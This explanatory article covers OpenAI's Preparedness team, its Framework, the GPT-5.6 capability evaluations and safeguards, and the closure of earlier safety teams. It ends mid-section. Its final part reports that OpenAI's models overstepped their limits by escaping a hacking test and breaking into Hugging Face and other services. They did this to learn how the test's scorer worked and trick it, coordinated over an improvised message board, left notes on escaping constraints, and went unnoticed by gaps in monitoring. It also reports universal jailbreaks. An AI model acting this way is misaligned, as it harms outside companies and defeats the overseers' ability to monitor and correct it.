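# Reactions to the August 2026 report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

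## What the Preparedness team did

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced its Preparedness team in October 2023. The team's job was to find out whether the company's most advanced AI models could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and if so, to develop protections. In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August.

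Researchers on the Preparedness team tested models and wrote up their findings. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it measures and which safeguards each level of capability requires. The Safety Advisory Group is a committee of OpenAI leaders who review the test results and advise top management on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Many reactions to the August 2026 report confuse the team with the framework and the advisory group.

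### The founding remit

In its announcement, OpenAI put Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge of the new team. His staff would measure what the most advanced, or "frontier", models can do, attack them from inside the company to find weaknesses, and forecast the dangers of later models. OpenAI named four areas of risk: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.

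OpenAI also ran a contest to find kinds of misuse it might have overlooked, with $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. Winners described crashing planes by interfering with radio frequencies, tampering with patients' doses and setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country. About 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, a risk that OpenAI later took off the list.

The team was also responsible for writing and maintaining a policy that tied test results to decisions about models. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023 that the company was driving its work on catastrophic risk through the team. OpenAI published the policy twelve days later as the Preparedness Framework.

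### The first Framework, December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. It had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which included self-replication and AI research done by AI. In each category, the Preparedness team would rate a model as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without protections. A model rated "medium" for CBRN gave real help to experts, while one rated "high" let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a threat.

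OpenAI could release a model only if its second rating, given with protections in place, was medium or lower. It could develop the model further only if that rating was high or lower.

The team had to keep the scorecard current, watch for risks outside the four categories and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, management and the board of directors. OpenAI also promised to retest a model whenever the effective computing power behind it more than doubled. The 2023 text described a three-part structure made up of a dedicated team "on the ground", the advisers and a final decision-maker.

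### The version in force in August 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the beta. This second version dropped the low and medium levels, which the company said had played no part in its work, and kept High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

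| Category | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
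| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research; one sign would be a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

OpenAI removed persuasion from the Framework, arguing that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, and left it to the company's usage rules and misuse investigations. Goldman and Kahn (2025) put that change in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological threats, self-replication, and the deliberate hiding of abilities during tests in a lower tier of "research categories", which it studies without binding thresholds.

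A release under the second version goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. It uses a version that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even so, the company treats the result as a lower bound.
2. Staff compare the scores with thresholds that they fixed in advance and send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed High or Critical. It can also ask for a "deep dive", for instance a laboratory study or an attack by human experts.
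3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways in which the harm could come about, match safeguards to each, measure how well those work and estimate the risk that remains. This goes into a Safeguards Report.
4. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, call for more testing or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
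5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Models with High capability must have adequate safeguards before release, and models with Critical capability must have them during development. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level.

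The process leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion. Scores inform the finding in step 2 but don't determine it, and OpenAI set no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize". Management appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and can make decisions without consulting them. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

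Outside readers had mixed views of the revision. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer link between tests and protections, and the greater attention to models misbehaving inside the company. It also objected that OpenAI had not stated how much assurance a safeguard must provide, so the text "isn't much of a commitment". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". His example was testing on models that OpenAI had specially trained to do better in a dangerous field. The 2023 text promised such tests, while the 2025 text mentions them as an example for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI plans to release.

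OpenAI had not published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by mid-August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI applied the 2025 definition of Critical to an upcoming model called Astra and could not rule out that the model met it. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the Framework before any model reached that level. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still described the update as forthcoming.

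### What changes if the team goes

In a February 2025 progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the Preparedness team's job was to identify, forecast and quantify dangerous capabilities. It described the Safety Advisory Group as a cross-company body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards. The group can request more evidence, but it relies on reports from the staff who run the tests.

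The second version of the Framework, from 2025, never names the Preparedness team. It assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, management and the board's committee, and otherwise uses "we" or "our team". Disbanding the team would have contradicted the 2023 version, which promised dedicated staff, but would not by itself breach the 2025 version as long as someone at OpenAI still ran the tests and wrote the reports. So a new system card (the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model) with Framework ratings is evidence that the testing continues, but it provides little evidence about whether a separate team does it.

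OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion text on the company's duties under Californian and European law, does mention the team's leader. It lists the "Head of Preparedness" and the Safety Advisory Group separately among those who may propose changes to the document. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, two months before the reported disbanding, the company said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

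### A worked example: GPT-5.6 and biology

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, shows the procedure in use a few weeks before the events the Financial Times reported. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of capability. OpenAI assumed that the main obstacle for a novice trying to make a biological weapon is a lack of practical laboratory skill, which people learn by doing experiments and seeing them fail. It therefore used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting as indicators for the High threshold. For the Critical threshold, which concerns experts designing something new, it used three tests of biological design.

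| Test | Threshold it informs | Score OpenAI set as the indicator | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (350 questions) | High | 31% | 55.5% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | High | 54% | 43.5% |
| Know-how that specialists rarely write down (60 questions) | High | 80% | 84.1% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | High | 36.4% | 48.0% |
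| Predicting which variants of a viral shell will package | Critical | 0.600 (rank correlation) | 0.529 |
| Finding the one protein in five that binds to a target | Critical | 30% | 7.6% |
| Designing DNA that binds better than a free tool's designs | Critical | 90% of comparisons won | 13.7% |

The pass marks seem low because they are based on how human experts scored. On the virology test, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its indicator at about the score of an expert who beats four in five colleagues. Sol scored nearly twice the indicator.

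The models passed three of the four High indicators and none of the Critical ones, so OpenAI rated all three models High in biology and chemistry. It called the rating precautionary and said further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. Two of the tests may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and the 84.1% figure counts every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI also rated the models High in cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement.

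Because the models were rated High, OpenAI had to put safeguards in place before release. It trained them to refuse dangerous biological requests. For Sol and Terra, it added detectors that monitor a model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a dangerous pattern, they pause the answer while a second check decides whether to block it. On all three models, a fast filter picks out conversations about sensitive biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which can block the reply. This two-stage filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases in a deliberately hard set of examples. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that keep probing, and it gives vetted research organizations access to some of the material it withholds from everyone else. The Safety Advisory Group received a fuller internal version of this account and made a recommendation, and OpenAI then determined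 that the safeguards were sufficient for general release.

Outside testers had found weaknesses before the launch. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, where the best models refuse over 90%. That figure probably understates the protection on the released product, because OpenAI had switched off its system-level biology filters for the assessment. The cybersecurity result is harder to discount. In every round of testing, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found "universal jailbreaks", which get around the safeguards on many different requests, and it often needed only hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported and launched Sol, though the institute expected to find more. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" standard evidently allows known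 weaknesses of this sort.

SecureBio's report closes by thanking the "OpenAI Preparedness Team" for the chance to test the model. This is decent evidence that a team of that name was still working with outside testers shortly before the July release.

### Three heads in under three years

Mądry led the team from its founding until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning. Fortune (2025) described safety as a related part of the new role. OpenAI did not announce the move publicly and seems not to have explained it further. Obsolete, citing The Information, reported that the move came days before US senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about safety at the company. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

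Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that July, and Tejal Patwardhan, one of the team's early members, managed its day-to-day work. Quiñonero Candela left the post around late March 2025 and announced it on LinkedIn about three weeks later. He said that years of management had taken him away from hands-on work, and that he had become an intern on an OpenAI team building healthcare applications. A company spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the second version of the Framework, which came out the day after his announcement.

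OpenAI appears to have named no successor for about ten months. The spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had brought "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work. The spokesperson said this more than a year before the Financial Times article, when the Preparedness team had no head.

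In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at a base salary of up to $555,000. On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from a safety team at Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*, quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI would be working with "extremely powerful models soon" and that Scandinaro "has his work cut out for him for sure". The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Altman called him "by far the best candidate" for the role. Altman also said "I will sleep better tonight", according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems*.

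Scandinaro's own post was less reassuring. He wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was a lot of work to do and not much time to do it. OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team just under six months later.

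## Earlier OpenAI safety teams that were dissolved, 2024 to early 2026

OpenAI had closed three other teams whose work touched on safety before it reportedly disbanded the Preparedness team. The Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI smarter than humans, closed in May 2024. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were ready for human-level AI, closed in October 2024. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission, had closed by February 2026.

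### Superalignment: what the team was for

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of making chatbots behave, relies on people to supervise a model, and that people can't reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI wrote that it had no solution for steering such a system or keeping it from "going rogue", and it gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

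The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research (the study of how to make AI follow human intentions), then use vast computing power to have it continue the work. To train that system, the team needed to grade tasks that people find hard to judge, so it wanted other AI systems to help. The team would then search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its methods caught the worst of them.

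Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike tweeted that most of the company's previous alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. It had about 25 members left when it closed, according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

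The Superalignment team focused on future systems. OpenAI said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models, and three months later it set up the Preparedness team to measure what its most advanced models could already do.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

OpenAI pledged the new team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Compute" means computing power, which AI researchers need for almost any serious experiment. Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount", AIwire reported. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, later called the pledge a key part of recruiting many people and said OpenAI broke it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's interview summary in *OpenAI #8*.

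Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to the pledged 20%. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity in between, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

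Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Altman and then reinstated him. One said the team had faced the shortage from the beginning. If that person is right, the falling-out between Altman and Sutskever can't fully explain it.

How far OpenAI fell short depends on how the 20% was meant to be calculated, which one source told Kahn the company never explained. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. According to a Tech Brew summary, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If the promise meant 5% a year, that was less than half of what the team should have had. On the reading most generous to OpenAI, the team was roughly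 on schedule when the company closed it ten months into the four years, but it never received the large share due in the fourth year. OpenAI doesn't seem to have made this argument in public.

As worded, the promise was smaller than people often remember. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI also dedicated the 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expected "many teams to contribute", so some of it could have gone to researchers outside Superalignment. These limits don't explain why the company refused the team's requests when the team's budget was so far below the pledge.

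### How Superalignment ended

Sutskever sat on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, and he told Altman of the decision. Most of the staff rebelled. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing, and he left the board when Altman returned. Kahn's sources said he never went back to work at OpenAI and had no role in directing the team after that, though some reports said he led it remotely. Kahn's sources also described him as the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its computing budget.

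Other safety staff left over the next few months. Fortune (2024) listed William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner. OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving too, and Leike posted "I resigned" immediately afterwards.

Leike gave his reasons that Friday in a series of posts on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted him as writing that he had been at odds with OpenAI's leaders over the company's "core priorities for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. He ended by urging OpenAI's employees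 to change the culture themselves. Sutskever's farewell was much milder, saying he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial".

Bloomberg and Wired reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams, a change that had begun "weeks ago". In Kahn's account, OpenAI did not tell the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them until after Leike had announced his resignation. These accounts can both be true, in which case the two leaders resigned from a team that the company had already started to dismantle.

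John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, citing Wired. By late August, he had also left OpenAI.

Altman wrote that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do". The next day Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer reply signed by both men. They said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "careful consideration at every step". Kahn read the reply as a shift toward testing models under development and away from theoretical work on controlling later ones. Testing was the Preparedness team's job, so in May 2024 OpenAI could present the end of Superalignment as a choice of one kind of safety work over another. That explanation would not fit the reported disbanding of Preparedness.

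### Reactions to the end of Superalignment

In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, published by the technology news site The Information, Holmes made a case for the reorganization but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Axios pointed out that Google and Meta had also spread their safety and responsibility staff across the company and had given the same reason, that safety work should happen throughout a company rather than in an isolated team.

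Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, criticized the people leaving. He wrote that people who share "a distorted view of reality" and see a great evil coming tend to grow more extreme until their employer sidelines them and they leave. The Decoder connected this to a theory that OpenAI's managers no longer expected AGI soon and had therefore cut the team's resources. But Schulman, whom they had just put in charge of the work, thought AGI could arrive fairly soon, which counts against the theory.

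The critics' case rested partly on the failed attempt to remove Altman. OpenAI's board had said it could not trust him to be candid, but he kept his job and the safety-minded directors lost their seats. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued that this could perhaps have been seen as ordinary corporate politics at the time, but that the resignations of safety staff made that view harder to hold. The people it listed as resigning included Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on AI governance at the company.

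OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticized it or even acknowledged that the clause existed. A polite farewell from someone under these terms is therefore weak evidence of what they thought. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it and was having the paperwork changed. He also said OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity back. Kahn's sources still stayed anonymous, some because they feared losing equity and some because they feared losing their jobs.

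### Kokotajlo's estimate of the departures

Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and quit in April 2024, refused to sign. According to The Decoder, he gave up money that he estimated at 85% or more of his family's net worth. He said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He still could not tell everything he knew, because he had signed other confidentiality agreements when he was hired.

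In August 2024 he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. About 14 people, or just under half, had left within a few months. The Obsolete Newsletter later cited the same Fortune article as saying "more than half", which overstates the loss.

The figure was one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, and Goldman did not list the original 30. The estimate is consistent with the publicly known departures. Goldman named Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and seven other researchers who had left. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner bring the total to thirteen, if all of them belonged to the group the former employee was counting. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate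 about risk, but did not give a different number.

Kokotajlo counted only people who worked on the long-term dangers of AGI. He said that others at OpenAI still worked on the safety of current models and that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. He attributed the departures to "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned toward products, though he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what could be published.

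OpenAI did add some oversight during these months. After closing Superalignment, it announced a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical decisions across the company. In August, it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on AI security, to its board.

### AGI Readiness, October 2024

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company could responsibly handle increasingly powerful AI and whether the rest of the world could manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. He had worked there for more than six years and had earlier led policy research. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that his teams had started the company's program of outside testing and led the work on its first several system cards. They also published research on AI regulation and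 on the social effects of language models. Until shortly before the team was dissolved, AGI Readiness included a group that studied the economic effects of AI.

Brundage gave no headcount for the team, and OpenAI seems to have made the team no public promise like the one it made to Superalignment. Murati, McGrew and Barret Zoph, another senior researcher, all announced their departures in the weeks before the team closed. News organizations were also reporting that OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. The Obsolete Newsletter suggested that these plans were related to the timing of Brundage's exit, but offered no direct evidence.

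Brundage announced on Wednesday 23 October 2024 that he would leave that Friday. He gave several reasons and said he found it hard to rank them:

- He lacked time for research he thought important, and some of it would have more effect from outside the industry.
- OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much" for him. He still thought it reasonable for a company to have such limits, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules.
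- He wanted to be less biased and for others to see him that way, since people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.
- He had done much of what he set out to do. The executives and the board had already heard a fair amount from him about the gaps he saw, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness as an outsider.

Only Brundage's point about publishing limits amounts to a complaint about OpenAI, and he qualified it heavily. Fortune (2024) made him sound more critical than he was by writing that he had described "increasingly restrictive limits". He called the job his dream job, encouraged people to work at OpenAI, especially on safety, and said he was excited to see it "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes". The company had offered to support his independent work.

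Brundage also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the rest of the world wasn't either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he distinguished being unready now from not being on course to be ready in time. Still, he considered the remaining gaps large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

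Brundage said in the same post, and in a message to his colleagues, that the team would be split up. The economics group, led by Pamela Mishkin, would report to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Everyone else would be "distributed among other teams". Brundage was helping to move some projects to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI safety researcher Joshua Achiam was then building. He didn't say why OpenAI was splitting up the team instead of appointing a new head.

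The Obsolete Newsletter was suspicious of the farewell. It said OpenAI had policed Brundage's publications too harshly, and it quoted a commenter on X who concluded that he had stopped advising the executives because they weren't listening. It also suggested that he might have held back criticism because other careful people may decide not to work at a company that a safety researcher has denounced. But it conceded that Brundage might simply have had few complaints, and his own words support that reading better. By October OpenAI had also said it would fix its exit agreements, so there is less reason than in May to suppose that a contract was keeping a departing employee quiet.

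Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified in court in May 2026 that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The company let team members look for other jobs internally, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do, and she left. The Mendocino Voice also reported that she learned in late 2024 that OpenAI would disband both Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but Superalignment had already closed in May 2024.

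Steven Adler, the safety researcher who later criticized the second version of the Preparedness Framework, left OpenAI at about the same time. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that when he announced his departure in January 2025, he called the race toward AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment. He was talking about the whole industry and did not attribute his departure to the end of any team.

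### Mission Alignment, reported in February 2026

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. Murati announced her departure the same day. The new team was supposed to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and to help employees and the public understand it. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, said part of the team's job was to check that the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission.

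The name "Mission Alignment" caused confusion. "Alignment" usually means the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend, which was Superalignment's field. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* includes an apology for calling Achiam OpenAI's head of alignment, and notes that this job was very different from his role as head of mission alignment. A count of closed "alignment teams" that includes both therefore combines a research group with one that worked mainly on communication and company culture.

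The news that the team had closed came from the technology newsletter Platformer, in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. It reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in the preceding weeks and transferred its seven employees to other teams, and that Achiam would become the company's "chief futurist". Other outlets had picked up the story by 12 February 2026, including Business Today in India, whose article *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) credited Platformer. Altman had announced the new head of the Preparedness team about a week earlier.

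OpenAI called Mission Alignment "a support function" that explained the company's mission and the effects of AI to staff and the public, according to Data Phoenix. OpenAI attributed the team's disbanding to routine reorganization at a fast-moving company. It said the members had moved to similar work in other roles, which it did not specify. dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world* reported that a spokesperson also said the work was now part of what the whole company did. OpenAI had said much the same about Superalignment in 2024.

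Achiam, who had been at OpenAI for more than eight years and had started as a safety researcher, presented the move as a new project. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he wrote that his goal was to study "how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". He would work with Jason Pruet, a physicist who had spent his career in the US national laboratories and government. They planned to write about large structural changes, including AI's effects on international relations, and about what happens when people can buy better answers by running a model for longer. Achiam did not mention any responsibility for checking whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission. He had left the company by mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

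The closure of Mission Alignment did not follow an upheaval like that of May 2024. No leader resigned in protest, and OpenAI had made no known promise that it could have broken. Data Phoenix called it the second time in recent years that OpenAI had dissolved a mission-focused team, after Superalignment, but left out AGI Readiness. AGI Readiness is the more relevant precedent because some of its projects had moved to Mission Alignment. Those projects had now lost the team responsible for them twice in about sixteen months. OpenAI did not disclose the new assignments, so outsiders could not tell who had taken over the projects or whether anyone had.

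### Which closures OpenAI confirmed

When reporters asked, OpenAI acknowledged the end of Superalignment and Mission Alignment and said each team's work would continue elsewhere in the company. The public learned of AGI Readiness's closure from Brundage, who was still an employee when he announced it and said where the staff would go. OpenAI does not appear to have contradicted him, and Campbell later confirmed the closure in court. The arguments over the three closures were about what they meant.

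"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW in a statement on 18 August 2026. TNW had published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), based on the Financial Times report.

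## July and early August 2026: the escaped models and the departures

Less than a month before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, OpenAI admitted that its AI models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. That summer two of its competitors disclosed similar incidents, several senior people left OpenAI, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown. OpenAI was also planning to sell shares to the public. The report therefore reached people already worried about the company.

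### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had stopped an intrusion into part of its systems. An autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little human direction, had run the whole attack over a weekend. The log of the agent's actions contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was and had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

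The agent had gained access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models or datasets.

Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI said the agent was its own. OpenAI (2026) wrote that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. The company had run the models without the filters that block dangerous requests on its public products, to measure the most they could do. It had meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out. OpenAI thought they had gone to Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, ExploitGym.

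Altman posted that OpenAI had had "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", Fatimah (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Hugging Face was fairly forgiving. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that he had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, but that he saw "no malicious intent", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

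On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had entered four accounts on four other services. The same day, an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that one of its customers was among the victims, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI said the unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had now deactivated. It promised to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group "under our Preparedness Framework". The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July.

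### How long OpenAI failed to notice

OpenAI said in its 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", but did not say when. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported a few days later that, according to its sources, OpenAI had realized its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face published its notice, by which time Hugging Face had already called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story had "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

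OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, largely confirms Reuters' reporting. The dates below come from two accounts of that report: Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission, and saw one using an improvised message board.
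- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- **8 July:** The main part of the attack began.
- **11 to 13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face published its notice.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data.
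- **19 July:** A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert. The same day, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI did not work out that it was responsible until nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. It conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

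The May and June warnings became public only after the Financial Times report, so they can't explain the mood in mid-August. But Reuters had already described other odd behavior in July. An agent had left notes explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether either was related to the attack.

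OpenAI missed the attack partly because it wasn't monitoring every run in which a model could use tools. It explained on 18 August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all tests and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools and models at least as capable as Sol, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

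The August documents also described more damage than Hugging Face had been able to report in July. Axios reported that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they had been able to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

OpenAI had also commissioned METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, to study the agents' behavior. They counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Correcting the common account of the motive, METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. The agents could already produce an answer to any task in the test, but not in the way its designers intended. OpenAI limited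 the study to 7–13 July, which leaves out both the earlier warnings and the week in which the company didn't know what its agents had done.

### Other companies, and the Astra slowdown

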